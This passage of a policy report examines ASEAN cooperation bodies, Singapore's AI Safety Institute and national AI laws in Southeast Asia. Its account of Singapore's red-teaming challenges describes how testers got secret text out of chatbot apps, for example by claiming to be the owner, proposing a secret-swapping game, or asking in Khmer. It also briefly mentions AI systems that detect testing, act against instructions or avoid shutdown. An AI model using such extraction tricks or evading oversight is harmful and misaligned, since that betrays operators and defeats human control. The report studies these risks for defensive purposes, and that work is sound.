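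Even if the centre had been open in October, it might not have changed much. Under the agreement, published by ASEAN (2025), the national authority acts first to put out the fires, and may ask the centre for help once it declares an emergency. Members' contributions are voluntary. Indonesia could still have declined Singapore's offer, although the centre's lists of experts and equipment might have made accepting help easier. Malaysia has proposed handling haze through the disaster-relief framework, but Lin notes that Indonesia would still have to consent.

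### Cybersecurity

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, helps organisations prepare for cyberattacks and recover from them. The ASEAN Regional CERT connects the members' national teams. It operates under a framework that the digital ministers endorsed in February 2023, not under a treaty.

The idea for an ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) goes back to an ASEAN technology plan for the years to 2020. In 2021, ministers welcomed a proposal for an information exchange. Singapore submitted a detailed plan in January 2022, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Strengthening ASEAN cyberspace with establishment of Computer Emergency Response Team* (2022). In August 2023, it offered to host the team and pay for its physical activities, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Moves Ahead to Establish the ASEAN Regional CERT*. The other members agreed in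 February 2024, and the facility opened that October. Its channel for sharing information followed in May 2025, about four years after ministers welcomed the proposal.

Singapore is paying the whole $10.1 million cost for ten years, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024). Officials from the member states sit on a task force that guides the team, and the coordinator role rotates, so Singapore does not control the work permanently. Malaysia chaired the first meeting. Malaysia could copy this arrangement for ASEAN AI Safe by paying for the secretariat while other members take turns directing it. That would ease the worry that a secretariat funded by one government cannot criticise that government, though Malaysia could still threaten to withdraw the money.

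National teams use the regional CERT to share information about cyber threats, attacks and online scams. For example, if Vietnam's team found malicious software in a local bank, it could send the technical details to the other teams so that they could look for the same software in their own countries. The regional CERT also keeps a list of expert contacts, runs exercises and trains staff. None of its eight listed functions requires a national team to report an attack, so each team presumably decides for itself whether to do so.

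The first exercise to use the new channel took place in October 2025. It brought 36 incident responders to Singapore from the ten older ASEAN members, Timor-Leste and five dialogue partners, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025). They practised responding to a simulated attack on devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet. The exercise is decent evidence that the channel works and that people know how to use it, but weaker evidence that governments will share details of a real attack, which might embarrass a ministry or a large bank.

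The drill was the twentieth in an annual series, so national teams had been practising together for almost two decades before they got a regional office. The office mostly provided a permanent base for cooperation that already existed.

### The digital economy agreement

ASEAN's newest binding text, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, also covers AI. Members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

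On AI, the pact seems to create only a general duty to cooperate, which a government could probably meet through limited participation, such as sending a few officials to a training course. SunStar (2026) reported in September that the Philippine trade undersecretary, Allan Gepty, listed "cooperation on AI and emerging technologies" among the subjects covered. Gepty added that AI agreements among members usually come under economic and technical cooperation, such as retraining workers, and that members would negotiate specific programmes once the pact took effect. Neither Gepty nor Singapore's negotiators mentioned a duty to test AI models or report incidents.

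Members that are ready can start particular projects first, as under the "ASEAN minus X" formula. This is sensible because their digital infrastructure differs so much, but it means a binding agreement can leave each country to choose its own pace on much of the practical work.

How the negotiators won over the poorer members may be more useful to ASEAN AI Safe than the clause. According to GovInsider's *ASEAN’s digital economy framework to cement regional integration*, some of these governments suspected that the pact would mainly benefit Singapore and Malaysia. The negotiators showed them estimates that less developed members, including Cambodia and Laos, would gain the most per person in relative terms, and resistance eased. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI safety, such as how much bank fraud shared tests in Khmer and Lao might prevent.

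### The banks' roadmap

The ASEAN Banking Council, which brings together the region's banking associations, cannot bind governments, but its plan is more specific than anything in public accounts of the safety network's Declaration. According to the Daily Tribune, the next phase of the council's AI governance project is to produce a roadmap that sets out deliverables, the order in which to complete them and who is responsible for each.

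The banks have a commercial reason to do this, because a bank that wants to use the same AI system to approve loans in Manila and Bangkok may have to satisfy two sets of national rules. The associations will also share practices for dealing with AI-driven cyberattacks, including risks from customers' use of AI.

The roadmap doesn't exist yet, and naming a responsible association does not ensure that it will do the work. Banks may also choose the standards that suit them best. But they operate the systems, so they could adopt a common test without waiting for legislation. The council's next meeting, planned for November 2027 in Singapore, will be a good time to check whether they have completed any of the work.

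### Does binding form matter?

The table compares the three older cases. The haze column describes the coordinating centre because that is the part of the haze treaty most like a standing regional body.

| | AHA Centre | Haze centre | Regional CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding treaty | Binding treaty, plus a second agreement not yet in force | Framework endorsed by ministers |
| Time from first agreement to operation | 6 years | 24 years so far | About 4 years |
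| Main funding | Members and outside partners | Voluntary contributions planned | Singapore, $10.1 million over ten years |
| Trigger | Request or consent of the affected state | Request from a state that has declared an emergency | Apparently a national team's decision to share |
| Record of use | 48 disasters by 2025 | None | Regional drill in October 2025 |

A binding treaty is not enough to produce a working body. ASEAN members signed the haze and disaster treaties only three years apart and got very different results. A treaty isn't always necessary either. The CERT operates without one, and the haze monitoring centre in Singapore dates from 1993, nine years before the haze treaty.

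A better explanation is what each commitment requires of the government that has the problem. The disaster treaty offers a flooded country help that it usually wants. The haze treaty requires Indonesia to police its own land and companies, partly for the benefit of its neighbours. The same difference appears within the haze system, where satellite warnings work without much help from Indonesia but prosecutions need its records and courts.

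A treaty still has advantages. The disaster agreement gives the AHA Centre a mandate that does not depend on each year's chair, which may also have reassured donors. But ratification takes time, and the haze centre is stuck largely because its members chose an agreement that six parliaments or cabinets must approve. Three cases are too few to settle whether a treaty is worthwhile, especially as disasters and haze differ in many other ways, but they make it unlikely that a binding text would make ASEAN AI Safe effective if its members disagreed about the work.

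Some of the network's possible tasks are much more like disaster relief than haze control. If a foreign company's chatbot helps criminals write fake bank messages, Malaysia and Cambodia are both victims and have good reason to share what they know. Examining how a member's own police use face recognition would be closer to haze control, because the government holding the records would also be the one under scrutiny. The network would do well to start with shared outside threats like the chatbot.

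ASEAN AI Safe will probably also take a while to become operational. If it moved as fast as the regional CERT, it would have a working information channel in late 2029. At the AHA Centre's pace, it would open in 2031. Both bodies also had an advantage that the AI network lacks, because ASEAN members already had national disaster offices and cybersecurity teams for regional staff to contact. Singapore has an AI safety office, but most of its neighbours are still setting one up or have yet to begin.

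## Singapore's AI safety institute

Singapore has more experience testing AI models than any other ASEAN member, so its AI safety institute is the most likely source of technical help for the region's planned network. The government started with plans to spread the use of AI and added safety testing later, and it still gives adoption higher priority.

### From strategy to institute

Singapore launched its first National AI Strategy in 2019, with projects in education, healthcare, logistics, security and municipal services, according to CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026). A second strategy in December 2023 aimed to more than triple the number of AI practitioners, to 15,000.

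In 2022, between the two strategies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems against governance principles. IMDA is the government agency that both promotes and regulates the digital industry. It later extended AI Verify to cover the risks of generative AI, according to its *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025). Project Moonshot, an open-source tool for testing language models, came out in 2024.

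Singapore's AI safety institute began as the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), for which IMDA and the National Research Foundation announced S$50 million in June 2022. The centre was originally meant to work on subjects including privacy protection, trusted data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. IMDA made it the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Using a centre that already had staff, offices and a grant allowed Singapore to have an institute within seven months of Britain opening the first one.

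The National AI Council came last, in February 2026. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs it. Its members include Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong and Health Minister Ong Ye Kung (Mothership, 2026). The council oversees national "missions" to use AI in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare (Fortune, 2026). None of the four missions is about safety, although Wong presented them as a way to develop AI responsibly.

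In May 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) updated Singapore's national AI strategy with ten priorities. Safety testing comes under the ninth, which is to enable "trusted AI adoption" (MDDI, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy*, 2026). The government's reasoning is that people and companies will use more AI if they have good grounds to trust it.

### Mandate, money and staff

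The Singapore AI Safety Institute's job is to lead the country's work on evaluating and testing AI. According to its *About Us* page, IMDA develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and other institutes, while the Digital Trust Centre leads the technical research with IMDA's help.

The S$50 million grant, which began in October 2022, pays for the whole centre, including training 100 researchers and helping businesses share data safely. No public figure appears to exist for the institute's own budget or staff, so it is hard to tell how much testing it could do for neighbouring countries. For comparison, the government has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, some of which will go to research on responsible AI.

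Much of the institute's testing is about languages. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and with Canada's to study whether AI models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. It also worked with South Korea's institute to test whether AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, leak data during routine work. The institute helped lead a joint exercise of the International Network, and it studies social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

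In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which it developed in consultation with the institute and more than 20 companies. Companies can use the kit to check what information an agent accessed, which tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

The institute does well on the five-part test for operational practice. It has a responsible body, funding, published methods and a record of completed studies, though its staff size is unknown.

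### The red-teaming challenge

One example of this kind of testing is the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which IMDA ran in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations. The institute counts such challenges among its activities. Most tests for bias in AI had focused on North America and Western Europe, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). A model could pass them and still repeat stereotypes common in Indonesia or Vietnam.

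In November 2024, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore. They represented nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. A partner in each country, usually a university or research body, helped choose them. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

The participants tested four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Aya 23 from the Canadian company Cohere, and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. Each country received three of the four under codenames, so that participants would not judge a model by its maker.

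Before the testing, the specialists met online to decide which biases to look for. They supplied examples from their own countries and voted on the categories that worried them most. The Indian group ranked caste first, the South Korean group added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese group described a bias in favour of older people. The organisers settled on five categories: gender; geography or national identity; race, religion or ethnicity; social and economic status; and biases specific to one country.

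Participants then had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to hack the model. They could not ask for a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable, but they could pose as someone who doubts whether to keep a new colleague who may soon become pregnant and ask how to raise this with the boss. A participant who got a biased answer flagged it and explained why it was biased, and trained annotators decided whether to accept it. A success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three. IMDA wanted short exchanges because they are easier to turn into an automated test.

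In one case, a participant in Singapore asked a model for a conversation between three prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The participant asked for suitable names but did not mention race. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matches local stereotypes about each group.

The specialists did one round in English and another in their regional languages, with these results:

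| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that participants flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Answers that annotators accepted as biased | 408 | 927 |
| Share of flagged answers accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% |

About 86% of the accepted cases took only one prompt. Gender bias was the largest category, at 26.1%. Flattering questions, such as which region's people are the prettiest, often worked well. The online round produced another 1,887 accepted cases from 3,104 flagged answers.

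These percentages are shares of the answers that participants flagged, so they do not measure how often an ordinary user would get a biased answer. The gap between English and the other languages is also less certain than it looks. IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English answers, while an annotator from each country judged those in its own language, so stricter marking in English could explain part of the gap. Some participants were probably also better at spotting or provoking bias in their first language.

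IMDA treats the findings as indicative and acknowledges other weaknesses. Participants put different prompts to each model, so the results cannot be used to rank the four companies. Some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and a model may have picked whichever came first. IMDA suggests repeating such questions with the order reversed. The results are good evidence that everyday questions can bring out stereotypes in all these languages, but they do not establish how much worse the models are outside English.

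### What testers have found since

A second challenge, in January 2026, dealt with data leaks. It had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Only five ASEAN members had taken part in the first. Participants tried to extract secret text from seven simulated apps, in English and in regional languages. Simple tricks sometimes worked, such as claiming to be the app's owner or proposing a game in which each side reveals its secret. An app might also refuse a request once and then comply when it was repeated.

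GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the apps were far more secure in English than in local Southeast Asian languages. One participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get an app's secret in English, but got it immediately in Khmer by asking whether the app knew any special words. This is only one person's experience, and if they tried English first, they would already have learned something about the app. IMDA promised a full report later in the year, which should show how large and consistent the difference was.

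The earlier hypothetical example of a chatbot with weaker safeguards in Khmer now looks quite realistic. Singapore also brought together testers from ten ASEAN countries, with observers from the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, before ASEAN AI Safe opened. The network could still help by making these exercises regular. IMDA found that human testing and annotation take a lot of resources and is looking for ways to automate them.

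### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss which safety problems most need work. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended a conference there on 26 April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from several governments' safety institutes. They all contributed as individuals, so the result did not commit their employers.

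An eight-member committee wrote a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, then revised it over several rounds of comments. The final text, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, covers points of broad agreement and groups research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. For the chatbot in the bank fraud example, this would include testing how often it writes fraudulent messages in Khmer.
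- **Development** is about building systems that behave as intended, such as a chatbot that refuses these requests in every language.
- **Control** means monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong, for example by detecting the gang's activity and cutting off its access.

Song and colleagues argue that competitors can share some of this research with little harm to themselves, as rival aircraft makers do with safety information. Song and colleagues left out research on AI policy, which probably made agreement easier, because Chinese and American scientists can agree that better tests are needed without agreeing on who should be allowed to sell which products.

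Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and the new edition came out in July. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the leading American companies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, banks and other parts of society for AI failures and misuse. The 2025 edition had treated this as a small part of control. The change followed a rise in incidents that prevention had failed to stop.

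The new edition describes three problems as particularly urgent. The first is growing misuse, especially for cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which Bengio and colleagues estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The third is the need for better ways to test and control models that can detect when they are being tested or that undermine human oversight. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it.

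The 2026 text is also closer to policy, sorting research priorities under subjects that ministries would recognise, such as child safety and biological security. Bengio and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Nobody has to act on this advice or fund the research. Still, employees of competing American and Chinese companies have both contributed to few documents on AI safety, and Singapore, a small country with a reputation for technical competence, was well placed to arrange this one.

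### Influence and its limits

In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, Teo (2026) told parliament that Singapore's approach to AI makes it a credible partner abroad. AI companies' willingness to sign agreements with the government gives her claim some support. OpenAI did so in May 2026, Microsoft in June and Anthropic in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. The Anthropic agreement covers safety evaluation, and in the same week the company and the institute trained officials and civil-society experts to evaluate models.

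However, Anthropic executive Michael Sellitto told The Business Times, in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*, that the agreement does not give Singapore priority access to the company's frontier models before their commercial release. Singapore is still seeking such access. Under the Microsoft agreement, IMDA and the institute will help write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could use frontier models responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*. The white paper may also help other countries, but it cannot require companies to give them models.

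Singapore does not appear to have a law that would let its AI safety institute test an unreleased model without the company's consent. Schwab and colleagues included Singapore in their study and found that no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The institute's findings are not binding, but the institute could report a bad test result to IMDA, which already regulates parts of the digital economy. This gives Singapore a more direct way to bring such results to a regulator than most of its neighbours have. But IMDA would need a legal basis to act, and it is also responsible for helping the industry grow.

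Incident reporting also depends on companies' goodwill. In October, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, asked AI companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. Sellitto said Anthropic would inform governments "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to the company.

Singapore also has a financial stake in Anthropic, whose models its institute evaluates. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. There is no sign that this has affected any test, and it might even make the company more willing to listen to Singapore. But because the state would profit from Anthropic's success, there is good reason to publish test methods and results in enough detail for others to check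 them.

### Plans for 2027

Singapore's plans as ASEAN chair put adoption ahead of safety. In a June 2026 speech, Teo made wider use of AI the priority, and also promised to align members' approaches to AI governance and make it easier to move data across borders, according to The Straits Times. This alignment could include safety, though Teo seems to have given no details.

Teo also warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", arguing that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, and should instead make sure they can govern AI and choose their own partners. This advice is useful to ASEAN's poorer members only if they can judge what those partners are selling, and Singapore's testing experience could help them do that.

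When Wong took over the chair in November, the emphasis was again economic. He called for a single ASEAN market and closer links in finance, energy and digital technology, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links* (2026). Both this account of the speech and The Straits Times' *Singapore to prioritise deeper integration and wider partnerships as ASEAN chair* (2026) describe AI as an opportunity for the region, but neither mentions AI safety or the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

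Useful safety work is still possible in 2027. The "governance toolkits" that Teo promised could include tests in Khmer, Lao and other languages, which companies could use when choosing a chatbot for their customers. Singapore could also run the next red-teaming challenge jointly with ASEAN AI Safe and invite Timor-Leste. That would give the network its first project without requiring Singapore to put safety ahead of adoption.

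## National AI offices and laws in Malaysia, Vietnam, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines

Singapore turned an existing research centre into its AI safety institute. Five of its neighbours had less to build on. Malaysia first set up a coordinating office and is still writing its law, while Vietnam began by passing a law. Thailand started by advising organisations that use AI, and Indonesia and the Philippines started with national strategies. Malaysia's choices matter most for ASEAN AI Safe because the network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur.

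### Malaysia's national office

Malaysia had an AI plan well before it had an office to carry it out. AI Malaysia's *About NAIO* dates the national AI roadmap to August 2022 and the first guidelines on AI governance and ethics to September 2024. According to the National AI Office (2024), the cabinet approved the National AI Office (NAIO) in August 2024, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched it that December.

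NAIO spent its first year and a half inside MyDIGITAL Corporation, the agency that was also preparing Malaysia's proposal for the regional network. NAIO relied heavily on outsiders. In Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026), deputy digital minister Wilson Ugak Kumbong cites seven working groups with 170 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. According to Yeoh and Tan's *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* (2025), the groups' subjects included AI safety. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP)*, MyDIGITAL Corporation also invited outside organisations to bid to develop an AI governance bill.

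Borrowing expertise is a sensible way for a new office to start quickly. But advisers with other jobs can't run tests every week, and a contractor leaves with some of what it has learned when the contract ends.

On 28 July 2026 the Malaysian government replaced NAIO with AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent company under the digital ministry. Bernama, the national news agency, had reported in June that the change would give the office authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs. AI Malaysia lists six functions: strategy, implementation, governance, international partnerships, training and the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, or MY-AISafe. The agency responsible for increasing the country's use of AI therefore also houses its safety institute. Singapore's IMDA combines similar roles.

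The new agency has a broader mandate than NAIO but does not clearly have more money. The 2026 budget gave NAIO RM18.1 million of the digital ministry's RM1.36 billion, according to Business Today's *Malaysia targets AI nation status by 2030* (2025). AI Malaysia will receive nearly RM15 million, or roughly US$4 million, for 2027, according to The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026). The two figures may not cover the same costs.

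The RM15 million is for a "safe and ethical AI ecosystem", with a target of 200,000 workers skilled in AI. If AI Malaysia spent all of it on training them and none on testing models, it would have RM75 for each worker. The same budget allocates RM30 million, twice as much, to a fund that will help 4,000 small businesses adopt AI and train 5,000 professionals. No separate figure for MY-AISafe's budget or staff appears to be public.

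The government launched its National AI Action Plan 2026–2030 on the same day as AI Malaysia. The plan's 28 initiatives are split evenly between particular sectors, such as healthcare and manufacturing, and shared needs, such as talent, data and governance. Safeguards come under "digital trust", one of the plan's five pillars, and are meant to build confidence among the public and investors, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*.

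The headline targets in AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026* are economic: 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of extra economic growth a year, 300,000 to 500,000 new jobs, and a place in the world's top ten for AI readiness by 2030. Malaysia could meet all three without its AI systems becoming any safer. A target such as testing the five most popular chatbots in Malay every year would give parliament a better way to judge MY-AISafe.

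### Can Malaysia test a model?

Besides testing models itself, MY-AISafe is supposed to help regulators that lack their own technical staff. If Malaysia's central bank wanted to know whether a chatbot was safe for banks to offer customers, it could ask MY-AISafe to find out.

The institute still seems to be at an early stage. In October 2026 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that it would establish safety baselines and systems for risk assessment and incident reporting, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026). Later that month Gobind described MY-AISafe as one of three technical projects under development to support the bill, along with a code of ethics and a platform for standards, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. The institute does not appear to have published any evaluations yet.

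Malaysian specialists took part in a red-teaming challenge that Singapore's government organised in 2024, so some people in Malaysia have experience looking for faults in language models with an agreed method. MY-AISafe would need to hire people like them, or at least keep a list of them, before it could run a similar test itself.

### Malaysia's AI governance bill

Malaysia's AI guidelines are voluntary. A planned AI governance bill would replace that approach with legal duties, but its date keeps changing. The government was in the final phase of drafting the bill in November 2025, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025). In February 2026, the government planned to put the bill to parliament that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026).

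By September, Gobind was saying that the AI governance bill could be tabled as late as the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October the expected date became early 2027, and officials were still drafting the bill at the end of that month. Malaysiakini's *PARLIMEN* does not list the bill among those passed or introduced in the lower house in early December.

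The best guide to the likely contents of Malaysia's AI Governance Bill is a consultation paper that NAIO issued on 10 July 2026, with three weeks for comments. Two law firms, Baker McKenzie (*Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill*, 2026) and Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), have summarised it. The paper proposes a Central AI Authority that would be responsible for safety, including supporting tests and cooperating with other countries on technical matters. The authority would also investigate incidents, issue directions to reduce risks, and help organisations comply through training, templates and supervised trials of new systems.

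The Authority could delegate some powers to existing regulators with the relevant expertise. Neither law firm identifies the body that will become the Authority. AI Malaysia is an obvious candidate, but it would then have to enforce the rules on companies whose use of AI it is supposed to increase.

The bill would place duties on developers, who shape what a system can do, and deployers, who put it to use. It would cover any system on the Malaysian market, wherever its servers are. In principle, an American company whose chatbot helps a gang write fake bank messages in Malay would come under the law. The bill would exempt personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security.

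The paper's basic list of harms is death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of liberty and the breach of any written law. The last is very broad. Fraud is a crime, so the fake bank messages could count as harm even if each victim lost only $400.

The paper then sorts systems into three tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk** covers any system that someone develops or deploys in order to cause harm. The bill would ban these, and the ban would presumably catch the gang's use of the chatbot.
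- **High risk** covers systems whose makers and users intend no harm but create a risk of it. They would need risk assessments, documentation, monitoring and human oversight.
- **Low risk** covers systems with no foreseeable material harm, which would face lighter requirements.

On this reading, the chatbot itself would probably be high-risk, as would most general-purpose chatbots, since nearly all of them can help somebody break a law. The final bill may need a narrower definition if the high-risk tier is meant to single out the systems that deserve more attention.

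In October, Gobind described a somewhat different approach, in which more capable and autonomous systems would need safety controls, testing, monitoring and human oversight before wider use. Gobind also cited Anthropic's reports of AI systems acting against instructions and avoiding shutdown. The October approach is closer to the British institute's concerns than the July paper, because the paper's tiers depend on intent and harm rather than a model's capabilities. But it would demand much more of Malaysia's testers.

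### Incident reports in Malaysia

Under the July proposals, developers and deployers would have to report all AI incidents, including near misses. A report would describe the incident, any foreseeable harm, the cause if known and what the company did about it. Members of the public could complain directly to the Authority, which would store reports, oversee investigations and issue findings. The new reporting system would connect to any comparable system that a regulator already runs.

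This design would suit the bank fraud example well, because it could link incidents that are each too small to attract attention. If the Authority received all forty complaints about fake bank messages, it could notice that they had a chatbot in common. Gobind similarly told parliament in February that reports would help the government identify patterns of threats faster.

A small team could also spend most of its time sorting trivial reports unless the procedure separates urgent cases from the rest. Rahmat Lim & Partners list weaknesses and unexpected effects as reportable if they could lead to harm, and AI systems have many of both.

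For now, a Malaysian victim can report the fraud, but no dedicated office takes reports about the chatbot. The National Scam Response Centre deals with scams, and in the 2027 budget the government promised an app from the centre that will check suspicious phone numbers, bank accounts and links. The app would help people avoid the gang's messages, but the chatbot's maker would not learn from it that the chatbot's safeguards are weak in Malay.

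### Vietnam

Vietnam has gone furthest in legislation. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, about six weeks after ASEAN's leaders declared the safety network, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees it. Systems already in use generally have a year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance, so some of the law's main effects will not appear until 2027.

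Vietnam's law divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against set technical requirements, before use. Companies must also report serious incidents to the authorities through a national AI portal. Malaysia is still working out who should receive incident reports. Its proposal would include small frauds, which Vietnam's requirement could exclude because it is limited to "serious" incidents.

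A legal duty to assess AI systems doesn't ensure that there are people with the skills to do it. Checking a medical device's paperwork and accuracy also takes different skills from testing whether a chatbot can be made to write fraudulent messages in Vietnamese. The law provides for a national AI development fund, which could pay for some of the necessary training, but the fund may well favour companies that build AI over people who test it.

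### Thailand

Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) has run an AI governance centre since 2022. The centre gives organisations guidance on using AI responsibly. The guidance is useful to a hospital that doesn't know what to ask when buying an AI system, but it is different from testing the system independently.

Thailand has been slower to pass a law. Officials have worked on several drafts since 2022, and ETDA released the latest on 9 July 2026 for comment until 14 August. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) describes a risk-based approach similar to the European Union's. If Thailand adopts the draft, ETDA's experience of advising organisations should help with compliance, but ETDA would be new to enforcing rules on unwilling companies.

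### Indonesia

Indonesia published a national AI strategy in 2020 that runs until 2045. In December 2023 its communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics, which has no penalties. The ministry, now called the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, consulted on a more detailed national roadmap in August 2025. It planned two presidential regulations, one to put the roadmap into effect and one on AI ethics. Both awaited the president's signature at the end of 2025, and their status since then is unclear.

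An Indonesian presidential regulation doesn't need a vote in parliament, so it should be quicker than a law. It can direct ministries and assign responsibilities, which would be valuable because several agencies have an interest in AI. However, it cannot create criminal penalties, so it is better suited to deciding who in government does what than to forcing a foreign AI company to change its product.

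### The Philippines

AI policy in the Philippines began as economic policy. The Department of Trade and Industry published an AI roadmap in 2021 and updated it in July 2024, when it also launched a centre for AI research. The Department of Science and Technology and the Department of Information and Communications Technology also run AI programmes.

Members of the Philippine Congress have introduced many AI bills but disagree about who should be in charge. One bill proposed an AI development authority, and a later Senate bill proposed a national AI commission. None of the bills had become law by the end of 2025. The agency with the clearest existing powers may be the National Privacy Commission, which issued guidance in December 2024 on AI systems that process personal data. Companies must report serious data breaches to the commission whether or not AI was involved, but this duty would not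 cover a chatbot that writes fake bank messages without leaking anyone's data.

### The other members

Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, ASEAN's newest member, have the least experience of AI governance. Brunei is rich, and its technology regulator consulted on a voluntary AI guide in 2024. Yeoh and Tan group Cambodia with Laos and Myanmar as countries still working on digitalisation and internet access, though Cambodia's government released a draft national AI strategy in 2025.

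*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), which draws on six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025, finds that governments across the region share several problems in managing AI risks, including poor data, weak cybersecurity and a lack of capacity. It recommends making national approaches compatible instead of imposing identical rules. This is sensible because the countries are at very different stages, with one evaluating AI agents while another is still connecting villages to the internet.

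These smaller states also have a direct interest in AI safety. Yeoh and Tan point out that scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia use AI to automate fraud, and cite estimates that criminals have trafficked more than 200,000 people into such work. Waiting to share information with Cambodia until it has a safety institute would exclude a country where some of the fraud starts.

### What the readiness studies measured

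The ASEAN Foundation released two studies on 10 February 2026, supported by Google's charitable arm, that offer some regional evidence on readiness. The foundation developed the first, the ASEAN Digital Outlook, with ASEAN's senior digital officials. The study assessed member states' infrastructure, governance and cybersecurity, and found uneven institutional capacity and gaps in digital skills and public trust.

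The second study, AI Ready ASEAN, covered students, educators and parents in ten member states. Vietnam Investment Review reports figures only for Vietnam and gives no sample sizes. Most Vietnamese students and educators already used generative AI. Nearly two-thirds of the educators had completed an AI course, a much larger share than among students. Respondents were confident in their abilities, but assessments showed gaps in their basic understanding of AI. Across the region, students used AI the most, while educators and parents were less confident.

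The most useful finding for safety is that people's confidence exceeds their assessed knowledge, because people who overestimate their understanding may be easier to deceive. A better measure of whether a ministry can test a model would count its trained evaluators, the languages they can test in and the evaluations they have completed. Singapore could provide much of this information today, but most of its neighbours probably could not.

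### Should capacity come first?

ISIS Malaysia argued in early 2025 that NAIO must establish its domestic frameworks and expertise before it could credibly lead ASEAN on AI safety. Other members would want to see that Malaysia could make ethical AI work at home before they followed its lead. Many also lack the skills to audit a company's model, so they would depend on the leader's knowledge. Yeoh and Tan similarly suggested that Malaysia should continue championing regional AI safety once NAIO had finished building its foundations at home.

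By this standard, Malaysia isn't ready. It has replaced its national AI office, its safety institute is new and its bill has not reached parliament. If a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur told Laos how to run an incident channel, it would be giving advice that Malaysia had not yet tried.

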